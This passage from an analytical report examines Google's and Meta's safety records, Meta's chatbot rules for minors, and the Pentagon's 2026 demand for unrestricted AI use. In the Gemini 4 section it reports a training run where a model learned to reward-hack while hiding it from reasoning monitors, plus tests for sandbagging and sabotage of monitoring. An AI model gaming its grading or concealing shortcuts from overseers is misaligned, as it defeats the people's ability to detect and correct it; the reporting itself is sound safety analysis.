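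While reporters were asking for the missing model card, Google DeepMind researchers published a 145-page plan for making AGI safe. The commentary *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* praised them for writing down a plan that others could criticize. Google was evidently funding serious safety research that spring, but it had not made sure that safety documentation would be ready before a product launched.

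### What Google disclosed about Gemini 4

Google was more careful with Gemini 4 Argon than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which everyone could access at once. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the model on September 30, 2026, as "rolling out soon", and Riley's *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026) reports that Google gave cybersecurity defenders access first. A model that finds security flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so a head start lets defenders fix some of their software before attackers can use the model against it.

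Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed on October 13. It is more than 90 pages long, while journalists counted six or eight in the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers misuse for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and includes a section on independent tests for each. The part on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons also considers whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately does badly on them. A separate chapter assesses loss of control. Google concluded that the model automates some AI research work but does not significantly speed up the research as a whole.

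The assessments of loss of control have no matching section on independent tests. Outsiders may have contributed in other ways, but readers depend more on Google's own judgment about this danger.

The most revealing part of the report is about a mistake Google made while training a model. Models in training sometimes find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it partly to catch such cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut there.

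According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in its solutions are a fair measure of how often it cheated, the number of hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty was probably the cause.

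The figures show how easily a developer can spoil one of its main ways of detecting misbehavior. A team in a hurry might have looked only at the 61% and thought the training had worked. The figures do not measure how often Gemini hides its shortcuts, because the run was small and was not part of any model that Google sells. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. It also reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

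Publishing the mistake helped other laboratories avoid it and gave Google's critics something to quote. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody noticed this when Google released the model because no test for the ability existed yet, and even a long and honest report covers only the dangers that people have learned to measure.

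The improvement began before Gemini 4, when Google published a separate risk report for Gemini 3 Pro. The parliamentarians' letter and the law may each have helped. In the summer of 2025 Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a safety and security report on each of the most capable models. A company that has to write such a report for regulators gives up less by publishing one.

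### Hassabis steps aside

Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026, before Gemini 4's release. He became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture.

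The other memos that day were about speed. Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work". Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the unit and reports to Pichai, wrote that its mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, but that the unit had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity". Google was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, which some employees blamed partly on low morale. Several leading researchers had left for competitors.

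Hassabis had argued that people inside a company who understand the dangers protect the public better than an outside board can. As chief executive of Google DeepMind, he could have told his staff to postpone a model, but as chairman he will probably have to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai. Pichai may well listen to a Nobel laureate whom he has just made chief scientist of the whole company. Hassabis may also have more time to press governments for the industry standards body he wants. But Google has announced no rule that lets the chairman stop a release.

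The change would matter less if Google had accepted the plan for independent directors that DeepMind's founders sought in the 2010s, because those directors would have kept their votes when Hassabis changed jobs. As it is, the restraint he provided can end even if no one at the company decides to care less about safety.

Jeff Dean left at the same time, after 27 years at Google, to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation in which Google will invest. He said the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, and suggested that this was harder at a public company like Google because of its duty to shareholders. He was talking about scientific research, not safety.

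### The share price in October 2026

Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% the day after it reported quarterly results in late October, which NPR calls the company's worst day since it went public in 2004. Alphabet was spending enormous sums on AI while rebuilding search to answer questions directly, a change that puts its most profitable business at risk.

Shareholders cannot remove Page and Brin, but the fall in the share price cost the founders tens of billions of dollars. It also made Google's pay, which is partly in stock, less attractive at a time when the company was already losing researchers to rivals.

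Investors who think Google is spending too much on chips want it to build less, which might slow the race. Those who want a quicker return on the spending want it to release products sooner. Neither group has much reason to ask for more safety tests, which cost money now and whose main benefit is avoiding accidents.

### Lost caution, or caution that was never about safety?

Geoffrey Hinton thought competition had made Google less cautious. When he left the company in 2023, he told the New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, and was now racing because Microsoft's new chatbot threatened its core business. Google's treatment of LaMDA and Bard supports his view. The racing models predict the same behavior, since a developer without a close rival can be careful with less risk of being overtaken.

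The other reading is that Google held LaMDA back mainly to protect its reputation and search profits, and that its real safety work came later. The timing fits this equally well. Once ChatGPT threatened search, withholding a chatbot no longer protected those profits, and Google stopped. Concerns about LaMDA also mostly involved false or offensive answers, while the Gemini 4 report covers weapons, hacking and loss of control. Google now tests for those dangers far more, and discloses far more about them, than it did in 2022, partly because its models have become capable enough to need it.

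The two readings share the point that matters most for trust, which is that Google gave up little by being cautious in 2021 and abandoned that caution when it faced a serious rival. They differ on whether anything better has replaced it. Google now tests and discloses more, but a company can publish a thorough report on a model without ever delaying a release. The staged release of Argon is better evidence, because Google gave up some early sales to let defenders prepare. But Anthropic was already limiting access to Claude Mythos, so Google was not acting alone. Google has yet to show that it would hold back a model for long while its rivals were selling theirs.

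## How has Meta under Zuckerberg weighed safety against growth?

Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta since he founded it, and the other shareholders together cannot outvote him, so he is largely responsible for its safety record. Unlike the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, he did not go into AI out of fear of the technology.

### Zuckerberg's views since 2017

In July 2017 Elon Musk told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization. When a viewer asked Zuckerberg about such warnings during a live broadcast, he called people who spread doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". He argued that opposing AI meant opposing safer cars and better medical diagnoses. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this, and that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

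By 2024 Zuckerberg was more worried about who would control AI. In a letter that July, he argued for releasing the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and retrain it. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that releasing weights would ensure "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". But he said on a podcast that releasing a model's weights might not be safe if AI capabilities changed significantly.

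In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that helps each person pursue their own goals. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He was more concerned about safety than he had been in 2017, though he still treated the dangers as problems to manage while developing the technology.

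### Safety through a balance of power

Zuckerberg's fullest statement is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026. He accepts that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, but rejects making one AI safe for everybody, arguing that people want different things and no single system can be aligned with them all. He says safety has to come from many people with capable AI agents keeping one another in check.

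He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had such a lawyer, trials would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix flaws in their own systems. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a lab to train powerful models and keep them for itself.

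OpenAI's founders made much the same argument in 2015. The main weakness of both is that widely shared power also reaches people who would misuse it. Two equally good lawyers balance each other because a judge hears both before anything happens, but no similar process takes place before a terrorist releases a virus.

Zuckerberg answers that defenders will have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. He also proposes that labs give the government early versions of models still in training, so that government engineers can fix critical systems before the public gets access. This plan is reasonable for software, because a company can release a fix within days, but it works less well for disease, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a virus takes to spread.

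He is less sure about biology. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and he would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge. If harmful cases begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". But the first harmful case might be a pandemic, and a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, though it can restrict a model it runs on its own servers.

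Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that the essay treats safety as a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control these systems. Zuckerberg thinks laboratories will have to let AI improve itself to stay competitive, but that people will remain in charge as long as they direct most of the world's computing power toward their own goals. Yet he supposes that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. With that advantage, an AI running on 1% of the world's computing power would match the other 99%, unless everyone else got its improvements too.

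He also argues that once billions of people use and scrutinize AI agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests, because nobody would adopt an agent they did not trust. But people can keep using a product that is bad for them, especially if its makers have studied how to keep people using it. Meta's own history is a counterexample. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram, and most American states have accused the company of designing the apps in ways that harm children.

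### Advertising, subscriptions and open weights

Meta earns most of its money from showing people advertisements, so it gains from every extra hour they spend on its platforms. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a federal jury in August 2026 that the company consistently put profit before safety. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that he said Meta makes no money from people who put its products down. In most countries, Meta also uses people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements to show them. Long conversations therefore give Meta more of people's time and more information for selling advertisements.

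Advertising can also lead a company to tolerate bad customers. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* honors reporting based on internal documents in which Meta projected that 10% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that it showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day. The company called the 10% figure rough and too broad.

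Subscriptions give Meta less reason to prolong conversations. Someone who pays $20 a month for an AI assistant brings in the same amount whether they use it for one hour or fifty, and each extra hour uses more of Meta's computing power. Meta still gains, though, if customers become too attached to cancel. Zuckerberg also promises free versions for billions of people, and advertising is the obvious way to fund those.

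Meta's business did not originally depend on selling access to AI models. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg explained that giving away Llama, Meta's family of models, therefore did not undercut its revenue as it would for a company that sold them. Outside developers improved Llama for free, and a good free model limited what rivals could charge for theirs. Having its own models also meant that Meta would not have to build its next products on a competitor's AI. Zuckerberg wanted to avoid that because he had long resented the rules that Apple imposed on Meta's iPhone apps.

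The policy changed after Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025. According to Fortune (2026), Meta spent $14.3 billion that June on 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta reportedly made offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars to some of the researchers it recruited from rivals. The unit's first model was Muse Spark, whose weights Meta kept private. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes the model as a test of Zuckerberg's investment.

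By then Meta had much more money to earn back. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans about $145 billion of capital spending in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. That equals 72% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta hopes to recover part of this money by selling AI subscriptions, which gives it good reason to stop giving its best models away.

Safety may also have contributed to the interruption in open releases, since Zuckerberg had warned in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about them. But in August 2026 he said Meta was resuming them because Meta Superintelligence Labs was now "up and running". Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and promised those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) calls these the largest American open-source models. If danger had been the main reason for the interruption, he would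 probably have explained why more capable models were now safe to release.

### What the chatbot rules allowed

In August 2025 Reuters revealed Meta's internal rules for staff and contractors on how its chatbots could behave. The rules ran to more than 200 pages, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reprints the investigation.

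Meta's rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could also tell children that they were attractive, and one approved example was a reply to an eight-year-old. It could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* adds that it could not describe sexual acts to a child during role-play. The rules also allowed it to give false medical information and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

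Meta confirmed that the rules were authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. The passages may well have been mistakes, but they had got past lawyers, engineers and an ethicist, who either did not read them closely or did not object.

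In a public letter, Senator Edward Markey noted that he had already written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, and took the late correction as evidence that Meta had "no regard for child safety". That is too strong. Meta did have rules limiting what its chatbots could say to children, though they allowed too much.

In January 2026, a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought out more evidence about Zuckerberg's own role. Internal documents indicated that he had approved giving minors access to AI companions despite warnings from safety staff that the companions were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected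 parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off. Stone said the state had picked its documents selectively and given an inaccurate picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*.

Meta made changes slowly. In October 2025, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Wang announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. Three months later the controls were still not ready, Juby Babu reported for Reuters, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters until they were. *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* (Oreskovic 2026) reported the decision days before the New Mexico trial. Meta could have suspended access from August, when it learned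 what its rules allowed, until it had built the controls.

### The delay and launch of Muse

Zuckerberg's best evidence that Meta will give up growth for safety is Muse, a personal agent that can act for users as well as answer them. He said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed it by several months to work on safety and security. Meta probably gave up a significant advantage by waiting. In his August essay, Zuckerberg called AI perhaps the most competitive industry in history and wrote that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable".

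But the account is his own, and he gave it while arguing that the industry did not need a joint slowdown. Meta was also trying to catch up with its rivals after Llama 4, and companies often postpone products that do not work well enough. Meta had a strong commercial reason to remove the danger behind the delay, since few people would give their bank details to an agent that leaks them. Employees still reported failures in the launch week, so the extra months did not catch every problem.

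Despite the delay, Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store in September, and OpenAI answered with a rival called Dots, Forlini reports. Zuckerberg says more than 10 million people have used Muse. The basic version is free, and more capable versions cost $20 or $100 a month. In October Meta released two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which will power later versions of the agent. The testing firm Artificial Analysis called them a "material jump in intelligence" over Meta's earlier models.

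This success weakens one of Zuckerberg's arguments. He warned in the August essay that any policy delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones get ahead. Meta then released an agent several months late and still beat its competitors to the top of the App Store. An agent differs from its underlying model, and one case proves little, but it suggests that a company can spend a few months on testing without losing the market.

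Vals, another testing firm, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. If Meta ever releases the weights of a model that good at finding security flaws, attackers will be able to retrain it to ignore its safeguards. Zuckerberg would expect defenders to gain more from the model than attackers would.

### The April 2026 framework

Meta published new rules for its most capable models in April 2026, on the day it announced Muse Spark. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control. Staff work out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe, test it without its safeguards, and assign it a risk level.

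| Level | What the model could do | What Meta will do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate or lower | Could not contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Release it |
| High | Could contribute substantially if released | Release it only once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Could contribute substantially while still in development, or could make a catastrophe possible that nothing else would, with no way to reduce the risk in the planned use | Continue developing it only once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |

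Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model from theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Its promise for high-risk models, a less dangerous category, has no such exception. It is odd to let cost limit security only for the most dangerous models.

Chief AI officer Wang and the director of alignment and risk, who reports to him, assign the level and approve the release. Zuckerberg also hired Wang to make Meta's models competitive. In August Zuckerberg partly addressed this conflict by announcing that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. He wrote that no one, including him, should make decisions about superintelligence alone. The directors' new role goes beyond what Google has announced, but Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board, so the directors can restrain him only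 as long as he lets them.

Meta reported that Muse Spark had strong safeguards in every category it tested, and found that the model could not act independently enough to pose a loss-of-control risk (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). It has also promised to publish a safety report with each major release. The report will cover any sign that training has taught a model to hide its reasoning.

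The framework covers only dangers that would be new, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to repair. It would not cover a chatbot that gradually made thousands of teenagers more depressed. Meta leaves such harms to its other safety processes, which produced the chatbot rules.

### The $17 billion settlement

On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay at least $12.2 billion and at most $17.1 billion in a settlement over harm to young users, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). The payments run over ten years. Every state joined except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day.

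The states had accused Meta of knowingly designing Instagram and Facebook to be addictive to children and misleading the public about the harm. The deal came in the second week of a trial in California, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, so the jury never decided whether those accusations were true. In New Mexico, a jury did reach a verdict, finding that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). When Torrez then asked the court to make Meta verify users' ages, the company said it might have to withdraw its services from the state.

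The settlement costs Meta a minimum of about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue. The changes to its products may cost it more. Users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day and blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must also hide like counts from these users and stop offering them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and can take concerns directly to the states.

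If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour, the night block starts at 10 p.m., and Meta pays up to $5 billion more. Meta presumably agreed to this because it would lose fewer teenagers to its rivals if they followed the same limits. By making the stricter rules depend on rivals accepting similar ones, the states solved a problem that also faces anyone who wants AI companies to slow down, which is that a company acting alone can lose users to its competitors.

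### Employees who spoke out

Cosmetic filters are a good example of how Meta has treated internal warnings. A former executive in charge of responsible innovation told a Tennessee jury that Zuckerberg had shut out her concerns about the harm these filters do to teenagers, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*. She also said that Meta's employees generally mean well about users' safety. If she is right, the problem is more how the company responds to reports of harm than the people who study it.

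Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave the Wall Street Journal thousands of internal documents in 2021. They included findings by Meta's own researchers that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Zuckerberg called the idea that the company put profit before safety "just not true". He said a company wishing to ignore such problems would hardly have paid for the research, which is fair, but Meta had kept the results from the public. He also argued that advertisers don't want to appear next to harmful content, and made a similar argument about AI agents five years later.

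Meta has fought some former employees who criticized it. In March 2025 it persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a memoir about her time there, because she had signed an agreement not to disparage the company. Meta called the book false and defamatory. That September Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta, alleging it had fired him for reporting security failures. Meta said he had performed badly and was distorting the facts.

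In its April 2026 framework, Meta promises that employees can report violations anonymously and will not be punished for reports made in good faith. But the reports go to Meta's internal governance staff, Wang, and the director of alignment and risk, so Wang would be one of the people receiving a complaint that he had approved a dangerous model.

### From social media to frontier AI

The chatbot rules show that Meta's approach to safety in social media carried over to its consumer AI products. In both cases, employees warned that a popular feature could hurt children, and Zuckerberg is said to have overruled them. Advertising cannot fully explain these failures, because companies that earn most of their revenue from subscriptions have had similar ones. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI.

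Meta's record is a weaker guide to how it would treat a model that could help someone build a weapon. Instagram made money from the long hours of use that worried Meta's researchers, but Meta earns nothing from a terrorist's questions and would lose little revenue by refusing to answer them. Employees and investors would also find it much harder to dispute the harm from a major attack than Instagram's effect on teenagers' moods, which researchers still debate.

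Meta has the same reason as its rivals to rush its tests or to interpret a doubtful result generously. Its history is more relevant here, because it shows how Zuckerberg has treated inconvenient findings from his own staff. He is also the only head of a leading American laboratory who believes safety calls for giving the technology to as many people as possible, so he is likely to see a warning about wide release as an argument for concentrating power.

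Meta has usually acted once outsiders could see the problem or a court was about to examine it. It removed the passages about children when a reporter asked about them, suspended the AI characters just before one trial, and accepted limits on teenagers' use during another. This pattern gives some reason to expect Meta to respond to the new auditor, and to outside testers if it gives them access. But all of those corrections came after children had used the products. Meta could make them because it still controlled the software, and it will not have that control over a model whose weights it has released.

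## What did each company do when the Pentagon asked for fewer limits?

In early 2026 the Pentagon told AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI, xAI and Google each agreed, on different terms. Companies seldom face the same demand within a few months of each other, so this is one of the better chances to compare them. But the dispute was mostly about what a customer may do with a model that works as intended, so it is less useful for judging how the companies handle accidents or loss of control.

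### Google's weapons pledge

Google had faced a similar choice in 2018, when thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used Google software to help analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, citing the principles as one reason.

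The same year, DeepMind signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Its founders had obtained a promise against military use when they sold the company. Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean also signed the pledge, according to *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner. Elon Musk signed it as well.

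On February 4, 2025, Google removed both prohibitions from its principles. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with their governments. Google would now ask whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweighed its foreseeable risks. Turner points out that Hassabis later said "nothing's changed about our principles", although the new principles allowed work that the old ones had forbidden. It is also much harder to show that a company has broken a rule about weighing benefits against risks than to show that it has broken a ban.

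Google was following its competitors. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all announced defense work within about a month of one another in late 2024.

### What "lawful" can include

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

The phrase rules out less than it seems to. No American law or treaty bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't prohibit weapons that select their own targets, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

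Mass surveillance can also be lawful. The police usually need a warrant to search someone's home, but government agencies can buy location records and browsing histories from data brokers without one. An analyst might need days to piece together one person's life from these records, while an AI could do it for millions of people. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

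Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon very little, and its real objection was to a supplier setting them. But Parnell's assurance does not bind his successors, and he did not say whether he counted the use of purchased data as surveillance.

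### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic already did a great deal of military work. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its ordinary commercial terms. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

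In the negotiations that began in the fall of 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei was partly concerned about accidents. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and Anthropic feared that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop the government and its partners from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government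 compel companies to supply what national security requires.

Amodei said on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

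### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon based the label on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other.

The first law covers adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a military system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description and that the government had illegally punished it for publicly criticizing the Pentagon. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote the memo justifying the label only after Hegseth had announced it. The day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here", which suggests that he did not suspect Anthropic of sabotage.

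The second law, from 2018, is broader. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision under it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers any supplier that might manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed, whatever the supplier's motive. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon is already using. But it trains each new version, and the judges thought the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old ones. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI.

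Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. If motive does not matter, a developer that trains its models to refuse some lawful military task for safety reasons might also qualify as a risk.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and exclude it from defense work, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Other federal agencies can still use Claude under Judge Lin's ruling. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20. On that date, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,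 judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### What the other companies accepted

| Company | Response | Limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as far as is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Refused on February 26 | Insisted on a contractual ban on both |
| OpenAI | Announced a deal on February 27 | Written limits, based largely on existing law and Pentagon policy |
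| xAI | Agreed in February | None reported |
| Google | Signed in April | A statement that the Pentagon "should not" do either without human oversight |
| Meta | No known negotiation | None for the US military, which Meta has let use its Llama models since November 2024 |

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Trump's order, and Sam Altman said it protected the same two limits. The wording OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limit by rewriting its policy, but the rules did not ban autonomous weapons at that time.

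Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He was hardly impartial, since he had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI. OpenAI did have one advantage over Anthropic, which could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI would run its models in the cloud with its own safety filters and involve its own security-cleared staff. A weaker promise may protect people better than a stronger one if the company can check that the weaker one is kept.

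Altman later admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. He also asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and opposed its treatment of Anthropic.

xAI had agreed a few days earlier to let the military use Grok for any lawful purpose in classified systems, as Axios reported in February. Musk had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, but xAI is not known to have asked for any limit on them.

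Google's deal covers classified work and "any lawful government purpose". The Information reported in April that the parties agree the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. "Should not" is an expectation, so the Pentagon could probably ignore it without breaking the contract. Google also has no right to veto lawful military decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

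Anthropic had also been willing to give up any veto. The LessWrong post *anthropic vs dow 6 the court rules* quotes a sentence Anthropic offered, under which the license gave it no right "to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision‑making". On paper, then, Anthropic and Google differed mainly on whether the two limits would bind the Pentagon.

Meta does not seem to have taken a public position on the 2026 demand. It had less to negotiate because it had already released Llama's weights.

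### The campaign inside Google

More than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified AI work. In March, Dean and other employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the brief, along with memories of 2018, made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google. The staff had some influence, but they did not stop the deal.

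Turner tried to give Google's leaders an alternative in a 25-page proposal. It included contract terms that would have banned the targeting of people without human control, and it called for a seven-member body to advise on government contracts. The body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days, and Pichai could have overruled it, but Google's AI staff would have learned of any override in a yearly report. The body would have been far weaker than the independent board DeepMind's founders had wanted.

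Turner says he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, and that they never answered him. He also says senior managers had assured him Google would not sign. His account is the only evidence for these private exchanges. He acknowledges that he campaigned against the deal, and he could not see what Hassabis or Dean said to Pichai.

He infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign, but Pichai might have heard such a threat and signed anyway. Dean left in August to start his own company and did not publicly link his departure to the Pentagon.

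Turner resigned in June, and René Mayrhofer, a computer scientist known for his work on Android security, also resigned over the deal. In 2018, Google gave in after about 4,000 employees signed the petition against Maven. The 2026 protest was smaller, and the government had just shown what it might do to a company that refused.

Turner thinks the deal disproves Hassabis's theory that having a trusted person among the decision-makers protects the public better than formal structures do. The deal is strong evidence against the theory, because Hassabis had signed a pledge on this subject and ran the unit that built the models, yet obtained no binding limit. However, Google also reportedly withdrew from a Pentagon drone competition after an internal ethics review, so its staff can apparently still stop a project that is obviously about weapons. But a contract for any lawful purpose gives them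 no particular project to review.

### Is it irresponsible to arm an elected government?

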